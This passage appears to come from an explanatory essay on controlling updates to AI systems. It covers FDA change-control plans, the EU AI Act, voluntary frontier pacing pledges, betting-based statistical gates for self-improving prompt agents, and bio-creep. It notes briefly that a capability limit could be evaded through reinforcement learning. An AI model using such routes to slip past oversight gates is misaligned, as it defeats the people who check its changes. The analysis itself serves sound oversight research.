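Suppose the manufacturer uses the same database of images to train the program to recognise pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the new function is exactly as sensitive and specific as the one for feeding tubes. The manufacturer still needs a new submission, because the plan does not cover pneumothorax. That seems right, because nobody has reviewed whether a sensitivity that is good enough for misplaced tubes is also good enough for pneumothorax, which can be fatal, or how a second kind of alert would affect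 the order in which radiologists read their images.

### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, describes an update made under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can forcefully breathe out. If these details are missing, the program uses version 1.

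The plan required version 2 to meet the same pass marks as the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of ten percentage points. The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
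|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10, but this doesn't show that it is better than version 1. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. The ten-task example near the start happened to have the same split, and it narrowly failed a test for superiority at the 5% level. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues are suitably cautious in calling the improvements "modest".

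Their choice of margin is harder to defend. They based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity is 31%, ten points below the estimate of 41%. By this method, the less certain a manufacturer is about how well its original device works, the more performance an update is allowed to lose. With ten times as many patients in the original study, the same method would have given a margin of about three points.

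In this case the pass marks are much stricter than the margin. To show at the 5% level that its sensitivity is above 30%, a version has to catch at least 33 of the 83 patients. Version 1 caught 34, so version 2 could have caught only one fewer and still passed. The pass mark limits the decline this tightly only because version 1 barely met its own target. If version 1 had caught 60 patients, the pass mark would have allowed a very large decline, and the margin would have been the main safeguard.

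Using the same 300 patients makes the comparison more precise, but the test becomes less trustworthy if developers learn from the results and use the same patients again for version 3. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

### How many plans there are, and how specific

Few new AI medical devices have a change plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The agency authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of these were in radiology. The two percentages probably differ more because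 the researchers included different devices than because interest surged in 2024.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what manufacturers had disclosed about their plans. They found a list of modifications for 90% of plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. These figures measure whether each element was present, so a protocol with exact thresholds counts the same as one with only a promise of adequate performance.

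Some public summaries are fairly informative. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the summary for Clarius OB AI, which estimates fetal age and weight from ultrasound images, lists four planned modifications and gives the reason, testing methods and impact assessment for each. Three are meant to improve performance, including one that would change the model's architecture. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements for each change, but manufacturers can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Outsiders therefore can't always tell how demanding a plan is. Fibresolve's margin is public because its developers published a paper.

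### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software for screening job applicants. The provider must repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

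Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. One provider might write a page about periodic retraining to maintain accuracy, while another might specify the data, tests and thresholds, as the FDA recommends. Medical device makers must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no directly equivalent concept of substantial modification.

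The exception matters only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 113 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, set the start date at 2 August 2026 for most of these systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that need outside certification under other EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider needs to check which dates now apply to its system.

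Outside review is also less consistent than in the American scheme. For medical devices, an independent certifier, known as a notified body, usually does the assessment. For many other high-risk systems, including hiring software, the provider assesses itself, so it can write its own list of permitted changes without outside approval. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The exception covers only changes determined at the first assessment, so a provider can't simply add a new kind of change to the list later.

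### Promises that companies make alone

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have started to propose rules of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic describes this commitment as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

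The 14-day wait differs from a change plan because it includes no test. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer may not release a candidate that fails. The 14-day rule, as worded, allows Anthropic to start using the model on the fifteenth day regardless of what the company has learned in the meantime. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, when training has finished, and which research counts as improving capabilities.

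Most of the criticism has been about the length of the 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström, a mathematician, finds 14 days absurdly short and supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits would add up to 84 days. Even a longer wait would be easy to abandon as long as it remained voluntary. Anthropic can shorten or end its experiment without asking anyone, and a breach would mainly damage its reputation.

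Outsiders have some chance of noticing a breach. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent examiners with access similar to employees'. They could see whether staff are using a new model too early, which is more than the FDA can routinely see of a manufacturer's updates. But the FDA can go to court to stop a sale, and evaluators who work inside a company by invitation have no comparable power. Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. A statute could let a regulator go to court in the same way, and could also stop Anthropic from deciding for itself how long to wait.

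OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies could, for example, agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and require each developer to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. This would work more like a gate than a fixed waiting period would, because a company without adequate safeguards would have to stop.

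Such an agreement would need a measure of capability, which could be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. But a company could get round a limit on perplexity with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

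An FDA plan can also contain a poor measure, but the manufacturer has to justify its measures to the agency, which can refuse to authorise the plan. Under a voluntary agreement, the companies subject to the limits would have to agree on the measure and on each revision. Any company that disliked the result could refuse to sign or later withdraw, unless a government made the limits binding.

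## Testing a single proposed change

Every change plan needs a test that compares two versions of a system. A developer can usually run an AI agent on another task within minutes, whereas each new result in a drug trial requires another patient and often months of waiting. The developer can watch the results come in one at a time and would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. A test built as a series of bets allows this, unlike the test in the ten-task example near the start, but it has somewhat less statistical power.

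### The same tasks for both versions

Suppose the incumbent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the candidate solves 68 of 100 different tasks. If the two versions were equally good, the candidate would still lead by at least this much about 12% of the time, partly because its tasks may happen to be easier.

Now suppose both versions attempt the same 100 tasks. The candidate solves ten that the incumbent fails, and fails two that the incumbent solves. The gap is still eight points, but an equally good candidate would solve ten or more of those twelve tasks only 1.9% of the time. Pairing removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, and it helps most when the two versions usually agree. If the versions had differed on 40 tasks, with the candidate solving 24 of them and the incumbent 16, the gap would again be eight points, but the p-value would be 13%.

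The candidate with 16 losses also fails 16 tasks that the system used to solve. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a gate that can count a loss more heavily than a win. If a loss counts double, the candidate has to show that it wins more than two-thirds of contested tasks, instead of more than half. Eight wins and no losses still pass at the 5% level, but five wins and no losses pass only when wins and losses count equally. The gate also limits the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

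These p-values are valid only if the developer fixed the number of tasks beforehand and tested once. Testing after every task, with no limit on the number of tests, would eventually let a useless candidate through.

### A bet on the candidate

The gate tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets on the candidate before each contested task. The gambler stakes a fraction λ (lambda) of current wealth at even odds, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ. Tasks on which the versions agree leave the wealth unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 0.05.

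If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gambler cannot make money on average. The expected multiplier is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1 if the two versions are equally good, and below 1 if the candidate is worse. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the candidate is better. The gambler's running wealth is an e-process. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain that the "e" stands for both "evidence" and "expectation" in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022).

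With λ = 0.5, seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁷, or 17.1, and the eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight straight wins are enough. Each loss halves the wealth, and it takes about 1.7 wins to make up for it. The table compares the wins this gate needs with those needed by a paired test at the 5% level that looks only once:

| Losses so far | Wins needed, single look | Wins needed, betting with λ = 0.5 |
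|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |

The candidate with eight wins and two losses ends with a wealth of 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or 6.4, and normally fails. It passes only if all eight wins come first, because the gate then accepts it before the losses occur.

### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α times the starting wealth:

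P(wealth ≥ 1/α at any time) ≤ α

Suppose many gamblers bet on useless candidates, and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth can't exceed 1, because no bet was in their favour. At most one gambler in twenty can therefore reach 20, since nobody's wealth is below zero and a larger share would bring the average above 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the underlying theorem places no restriction on when to stop, mainly because the wealth can't be negative.

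For λ = 0.5, the true chance of ever accepting a useless candidate is between 3.3% and 5%. It is below 5% because the last win slightly overshoots the target of 20, taking the gambler's wealth to somewhere between 20 and 30.

The inequality covers every moment at once, so the developer may stop for any reason. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) lists some acceptable reasons, including "stop when your boss tells you to". The developer may also stop at a promising wealth of 12 and resume a month later with new tasks.

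The developer still has to choose each stake before seeing the outcome, and can't go back to a wealth of 1 after a bad start without treating this as a new test. The tasks also have to arrive in a way that keeps the bets fair. If the test contains runs of near-identical tasks, a win on one makes a win on the next more likely, so a useless candidate can win many bets in a row through a single piece of luck.

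### Betting compared with alpha spending

Alpha spending, unlike an e-process, needs a planned maximum amount of information. Ter Schure and colleagues point out that if a promising trial reaches that maximum without a significant result, it can't be extended without losing control of the error rate.

This freedom reduces power, because the test reserves part of its permitted error for tasks that may never come. Within the first ten contested tasks, a useless candidate can reach a wealth of 20 only by winning the first eight, which happens 0.4% of the time. If testing stops after the tenth, the rest of the 5% goes unused. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that committing to a maximum number of tasks allows a lower threshold. In this example, a developer who promises to stop after ten contested tasks could accept a candidate at a wealth of 8.5, and a useless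 one would pass 3.9% of the time. If the developer then continued past the tenth task, the 5% limit might no longer hold.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 evenly spaced looks at the data. A conventional design with an O'Brien-Fleming type threshold detected the treatment effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a betting test. Under continuous monitoring, however, the betting test had the higher power.

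Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that each of the two methods can be rewritten as the other. Multiplying the wealth by α gives the error probability still available for the rest of the test. After eight wins and two losses, this is 0.05 × 6.4, or 0.32. The developer could therefore finish with one ordinary test on fresh tasks at the 32% level. If that test had ten contested tasks, seven wins would be enough, and the false-acceptance rate for the whole procedure would still be at most 5%. But if the candidate failed, no error probability would be left for further testing. According to Brannath and Fischer, the main difference in emphasis is that adaptive trials usually try to use up the full error rate, while e-processes keep the option to continue.

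The conventional test is better for a manufacturer that has 400 labelled X-rays and doesn't expect to get more. Betting suits a developer who can easily generate new tasks and doesn't know how many it will take to test a candidate.

### When the bet is too large

A candidate that wins 60% of contested tasks is clearly better than the incumbent, but a gambler who bets half their current wealth on it each time will probably lose nearly all of it. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the gambler has about 3% of their starting wealth left (1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.03). Even with unlimited tasks, the candidate has less than a 49% chance of ever being accepted.

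This seems odd, because each bet is in the gambler's favour. The average wealth does grow, by 10% per task, but a few very lucky gamblers account for nearly all of the growth. A typical gambler's wealth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. If the candidate wins a share p of contested tasks, this is

p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.5, the typical gambler breaks even when p is about 0.63. When p is lower, the typical gambler loses money even if the candidate is better.

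The gambler's wealth typically grows fastest with a stake of λ = 2p − 1, a result that goes back to John Kelly in 1956. If a candidate wins 75% of contested tasks, the best stake is 0.5, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 23 of those tasks. If it wins 60%, the best stake is 0.2, and reaching 20 typically takes about 150 tasks. Staking everything is the worst choice, since a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing to bet.

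The developer doesn't know p beforehand but can split the starting wealth among several stakes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, put a quarter of the wealth on each of four stakes, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and add up the resulting wealth. The total is still an e-process because it is the combined wealth of four gamblers who each play a fair game. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the total is about 2.8, compared with 0.03 for the single stake of 0.5. It reaches 20 after about 215 contested tasks at the same win rate. Like the single stake, the mixture accepts a candidate after eight straight wins.

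The total can't fall below a quarter of what the best of the four stakes would have earned alone, which limits how much a developer can lose by not knowing p. But the developer has to fix the weights before betting because, as Wu and colleagues warn, it can't run all four bets and then report only the most successful one.

### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn applied the bet with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05 to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The agents used open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The gate used results on the same 40 school maths problems every round, and a separate audit on 120 problems measured whether accepted edits had really helped.

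In the planted-gain setting, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into the prompt, so that removing it would produce a large improvement. The smallest model could not do the maths even without that instruction, so only the other two were used. In the no-gain setting, no large improvement was available, and the models' outputs were partly random, which made the scores noisier. In the table, "greedy" means accepting any candidate with a higher score, and "fixed-sample" means applying a paired test to the results once.

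| Setting and model size | Gate | Changes accepted per run | Judged false by the audit | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| | Fixed-sample | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Planted gain, 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | Fixed-sample | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No gain, 0.5 billion | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
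| | Fixed-sample | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| No gain, 1.5 billion | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| | Fixed-sample | 0.7 | 67% | 0 |
| | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| No gain, 3 billion | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | Fixed-sample | 0.0 | none accepted | 0 |
| | PACE | 0.0 | none accepted | 0 |

The agents differed most clearly in how often they changed. When no real gain was available, greedy agents rewrote themselves 13 to 21 times per run, while agents with statistical gates hardly changed. The evidence that greedy agents were also less accurate is weaker. With the larger model they scored 20 points lower, but this was due to a few bad runs, and their results varied so much (a standard deviation of 30 points) that ZayxShawn treats the gap as within the noise.

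The planted-gain results come from five runs per model and the no-gain results from only three. PACE's 0% therefore means no false acceptances out of five, which is compatible with a true share as high as 45%. The 33% figures are just as uncertain, because an average of 0.3 acceptances over three runs is one acceptance in total. The percentage appears to be an average over runs, with the two runs that accepted nothing counted as zero, and if so, that one acceptance was false.

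The audit also gives only an estimate. If two versions get different results on a tenth of the 120 problems, the measured difference has a standard error of about three percentage points. An edit with a real gain of one point would look useless or harmful more than a third of the time.

The experiments don't show much advantage for betting over the fixed-sample test, which did equally well in the planted-gain setting. A gain of 57 points means about 23 more wins than losses on 40 problems, which any reasonable test would detect. ZayxShawn also tried a milder bad instruction that lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 18 points, equivalent to about seven net wins. PACE recovered 14 points with no false acceptances. Greedy recovered all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

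With the 1.5-billion model in the planted-gain setting, PACE scored 1,712 problems, 18% fewer than greedy's 2,080. ZayxShawn attributes the difference to stopping early, but this explanation is incomplete because the published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate. That happened once per run and could avoid at most 32 problems. The program presumably also abandoned some candidates early. A fixed-sample gate can't reduce the count this way because it always runs all 40 problems.

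PACE's guarantee covers each candidate separately, not the whole run, and reusing the same 40 problems to guide later proposals weakens it further.

### Do strict gates produce better systems?

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested PACE's rule on prompt edits by Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and measured each edit's real effect on problems not used in the decision. When each decision used 16 fresh problems, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The average PACE decision raised it by 0.02 points, mainly because PACE accepted almost no edits. PACE accepts an edit only if it has at least eight more wins than losses, which rarely happens with 16 problems. With 128 problems per decision, the average gain was 0.50 points for greedy and 0.43 for PACE.

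Over whole runs, a strict gate could lead to worse results. On a task of sorting questions into categories, a fixed-sample paired test with 16 problems ended 7.4 points below greedy with one model and 12.3 points below with another. The runs began with a one-sentence prompt, and on this task at least three-quarters of the first rewrites improved it. A strict gate rejected many of these good edits. In their main study, whose design they had fixed beforehand, Hu and Tang also did not see the decline that ZayxShawn saw in greedy agents.

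Wang and colleagues report the opposite result with newer and larger models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2. Their gate produced a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and task, by 8.7 points on average. Their tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is luck. The results may also differ because their agents start from a long document of working instructions, where a careless change can do more damage than in a one-sentence prompt.

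Hu and Tang's mathematics supports this explanation by showing that the right threshold rises as harmful proposals become more common. But a gate they calibrated on earlier runs still ended about two points below greedy, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger test helped more on the question-sorting task, where using 256 problems instead of 16 raised greedy's gain with the smaller model from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

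## How small permitted losses add up

A gate that allows small losses and compares each candidate with the current version can let a system get steadily worse, even if it tests every change correctly. After one small decline, the next candidate only has to come close to a version that is already worse than the original. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

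When an effective drug exists for a deadly disease, giving trial patients a placebo is usually unethical. Researchers compare the new drug with the existing one instead, and often they only try to show that the new drug is not much worse. A slightly less effective drug may still be worth having if it is safer or easier to take.

But drug B can pass such a trial against drug A, and drug C can then pass one against drug B, without anyone comparing C with A. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates the danger with four treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care, each tested only against the one before. Patients who don't stick to their assigned treatment increase this danger, because the two groups then look more alike. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing the new drug can rise from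 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

*New Drug Approval* (2010), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 43 of 175 applications for new drugs submitted between 2002 and 2009 included non-inferiority trials, and that the FDA approved 18 of them on that evidence. The margins ranged from 5% to 20%. According to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010), GAO found no evidence of bio-creep. This is only mildly reassuring, since bio-creep takes several generations of drugs and the audit covered eight years.

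The main protection is to base the margin on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. Fleming, Krause and colleagues (2021) describe a common method in *COVID-19 vaccine trials*. Researchers take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the comparator's effect in those trials, and require the new product to preserve at least half of that effect. The method assumes that the comparator works as well now as it did then (the constancy assumption).

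Fleming and colleagues show how large the error can be when a researcher assumes that an old vaccine still works as well as it once did. Suppose the old vaccine prevents 95% of cases over two months but only 88% over six. A new vaccine that prevents 30% of cases over six months would then let through about 5.8 times as many cases as the old one (70% against 12%). A researcher who wrongly assumes that the old vaccine still lets through only 5% will multiply 5% by 5.8, get about 29%, and conclude that the new vaccine prevents 71% of cases rather than 30%.

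Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials, one against placebo followed by ten non-inferiority trials. The first drug cut the rate of bad outcomes by a third, and each later drug had to preserve half of its comparator's effect. When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, bio-creep was rare. In the worst setting, 6% of chains ever approved an ineffective drug, meaning one that cut the rate by no more than about 9%. The worst-case figure rose to 16% when the share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%. Larger trials lowered the 6% to 1%, but the 16% only to 10%.

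The first trial in the chain mattered a great deal. In one setting, 19 of 1,000 chains approved an ineffective drug. In those chains, the first trial typically estimated the first drug's benefit at about 48%, compared with 42% in the other chains. The true figure was about a third. Later trials measure only differences between drugs, so an exaggerated first result makes every later drug look better than it is.

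The margins used in real trials may not be strict enough to prevent an average decline. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated which new treatments would pass. If 69% of new treatments were worse than their comparators, 52% of those that passed would be worse too. The 69% is probably too high, since they cite two surveys that found new treatments in such trials to be about as good as their comparators on average. If half the new treatments were worse, 36% of those that passed would be worse.

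### Why software is more exposed

In a drug trial, the comparator usually stays the same, and years may pass before another drug becomes the standard. For an AI system, the comparator is the current version, which can change with every accepted update. With Composer's five-hour update cycle, a gate that allowed a tiny loss in each update could allow more than sixty such losses in two weeks.

Suppose a diagnostic program correctly diagnoses 80% of cases, and the gate accepts any candidate shown, at the 5% level, to be less than five percentage points worse than the incumbent. A candidate that is really 2.5 points worse meets this standard. After ten such updates, the program correctly diagnoses only 55% of cases, even though every test result was correct.

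A bigger test doesn't stop small permitted losses from adding up, because more data make it easier to confirm that a loss is within the margin. If the two versions disagree on a tenth of cases, the candidate that is 2.5 points worse passes a paired test about 48% of the time with 400 cases, 81% with 1,000 and 97% with 2,000.

An average score can also make a serious loss look small. If an update breaks half the tasks of one kind, and that kind makes up 5% of the test, the overall score falls by only 2.5 points.

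Unlike drug researchers, software developers can compare a candidate directly with the original on current test cases, because running an old program on them harms nobody. They don't have to infer the comparison from a chain of past results. A direct comparison does require keeping the original in working order, which for an agent means keeping its model and tools as well as its prompts.

### Three choices of comparator

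Feng and colleagues' rule requires an acceptable update to be non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one, but this is not enough to stop bio-creep. In the example below, the non-inferiority margin is five points, and each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable against the latest version? | Acceptable against the original? |
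|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | | |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Yes | No |

Each update looks like a reasonable trade, but after four the program is 2.5 points worse on both measures. A gate that also compared candidates with the original would have rejected the second update, which is no better than the original on either measure.

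Comparing candidates only with the original has a different weakness. Suppose the program has since improved to 90% on both measures. A candidate with 81% sensitivity and 76% specificity would still be acceptable compared with the original, so a single update could undo nearly all the progress.

To keep small losses from adding up, Feng and colleagues compare each candidate with every version accepted so far. No measure can then fall more than five points below the best level that any accepted version has reached, unless a test gives a wrong result. However, each acceptance increases the number of tests that later candidates must pass.

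### Counting bad approvals

Running many tests on one candidate normally calls for a correction such as Bonferroni's. Feng and colleagues avoid this with gatekeeping, which means running the tests in a fixed order, here from the oldest accepted version to the newest, and stopping at the first failure. Suppose a candidate is acceptable compared with the first three versions but not the fourth. It can be accepted only if it passes the fourth test by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5% if each test runs at the 5% level. Later tests can't raise the chance of acceptance above 5%, because they can only block the candidate.

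The candidate has a set number of steps in which to pass, as data from new patients arrive. An alpha-spending function divides its permitted error among the repeated tests. If the gate accepts another version in the meantime, the candidate must also pass a test against that version.

Gatekeeping limits the error for one candidate. To limit it over many, Feng and colleagues cap the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals in a rolling window, such as the last 15 steps. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier accepted version. Their simulations set the cap at 0.2. Each candidate's tests use up part of this allowance, which becomes available again once those tests leave the window. With one candidate per step and the allowance split evenly across 15 steps, each candidate would get an error level of a little over 1%.

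The chance of any bad approval within a window is therefore at most 20%. But the limit resets as the window moves, so ten successive windows could contain two bad approvals on average. An infinite window would extend this guarantee to the system's whole lifetime, but the gate would never recover any of its allowance and would eventually have almost none left.

For systems where an occasional drop is tolerable, Feng and colleagues propose a looser limit, the bad approval ratio:

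expected bad approvals in the window ÷ (1 + expected new benchmarks in the window)

A benchmark is an accepted version that has also proved superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin for loss. A limit of 0.2 allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals in a window with no new benchmarks, and an average of one in a window with four. The developer therefore gets more leeway by making real improvements. A second ratio limits false benchmarks in the same way, because otherwise the developer could get this leeway by luck.

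The ratio doesn't use the number of approvals as its denominator because a developer could easily inflate that number. Two versions can each be an acceptable replacement for the other if one has slightly better sensitivity and the other slightly better specificity. By switching back and forth between them, the developer could accumulate harmless approvals, which would allow more bad approvals at the same ratio.

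### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of five percentage points. In the first, which lasted 200 steps, the proposer tried to cause bio-creep by always making the kind of trade shown in the table above. In the second, which lasted 100 steps, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately declined for ten steps and improved for ten. The table gives the final sensitivity, and specificity was within half a point of it throughout.

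| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Updates accepted | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Compare with latest version | 71.5% | 8.9 | 80.1% | 2.7 |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 1.2 | 74.9% | 42.4 |
| Limit bad approval count | 77.8% | 1.0 | 79.9% | 1.9 |
| Limit bad approval ratio | 77.7% | 0.9 | 79.9% | 1.9 |

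In the steady-decline simulation, testing only against the latest version lowered both measures from about 79% to 72%. The two policies with error control accepted about one update each and ended near 78%. The gate that tested only against the original did equally well in this simulation. In the rise-and-fall simulation, however, it accepted 42 updates, both good and bad, and ended about five points below the others.

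Testing against the latest version narrowly worked best in the rise-and-fall simulation, so this comparator doesn't always lead to decline. It does so when proposals keep landing just inside the margin, as the steady-decline simulation forces them to. Feng and colleagues argue that this could happen without ill intent, for example if a manufacturer keeps trying to make its program simpler or cheaper. The simulated decline was also slow, with about nine updates in 200 steps. Those steps would take nearly 17 years if they were monthly, but six weeks on Composer's five-hour cycle, if enough test data arrived in that time.

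Two more simulations measured the performance lost to caution when proposals were mostly good. In one, the developer retrained a simple model on a growing dataset for 40 steps. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but they reached it at different speeds. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 92.2% when the gate accepted everything, 84.0% when it tested against the latest version, and 82.5% under either form of error control. On average, the policies with error control therefore missed about ten more of every hundred sick patients than the policy that accepted everything.

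In the other, which lasted 20 steps, the developer kept proposing versions four points better than the current one. All the policies that allowed updates reached about 80% on both measures. The average over the run was 79.0% for accepting everything, 77.0% for testing against the latest version, 75.7% with a limit on the bad approval ratio and 75.3% with a limit on the count. The ratio limit did slightly better than the count limit because the developer was earning benchmarks.

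In the retraining simulation, the cautious policies could catch up by waiting, because the model kept improving and the developer eventually proposed a version whose gain was easy to detect. Waiting didn't help in the 20-step simulation, because each new proposal was only four points better than the incumbent, no matter how many the gate had already rejected. A delay in accepting one version therefore delayed the next. A developer with only one good idea might never get it accepted.

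### When the ranking of versions changes

The error control assumes that a version that is better today will stay better tomorrow. Feng and colleagues tested this by letting performance rise and fall in waves over 100 steps, with every candidate worse than the incumbent on average. When the candidate and the incumbent rose and fell together, the gate that limited the bad approval count correctly accepted almost nothing. Performance dropped from about 71% to 65%, but the original program's performance dropped by the same amount when it was left unchanged.

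When the waves were out of step, a bad candidate looked better than the incumbent for part of each cycle. The gate, which was designed to prevent decline, accepted 0.8 updates per run on average and ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a program that never changed. That 14-point gap depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole run, the gate still did worse, by 2.4 points (68.7% against 71.1%).

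A stricter error level would not solve this, because the data were accurate when the gate used them and only later went out of date. Errors also become hard to define, since an approval that looks bad next month may look good the month after. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

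### Replacing the reference version

Comparing each new version with every accepted one becomes unwieldy for an agent that changes hundreds of times. Lonkar's single fixed reference for protected abilities avoids this, and the total permitted loss doesn't grow with the number of updates. If the reference scores 80% and the margin is two points, no accepted version should score below 78%.

However, a reference eventually goes out of date. If the agent improves to 90%, a reference at 80% allows it to lose most of that gain. Moving the reference up to the current version restores the protection. But if a developer can do this freely, bio-creep returns, because each new reference may be a little worse than the last on some ability.

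Lonkar therefore requires a "bridge test" before any replacement. The proposed reference has to show, on fresh tasks, that it is no more than a stated tolerance worse than the old one on each protected ability. The test also takes its share of the overall error budget. If ε is the current margin and ρ₀, ρ₁ and so on are the tolerances of the K replacements so far, then

total loss since the original reference ≤ ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρₖ₋₁

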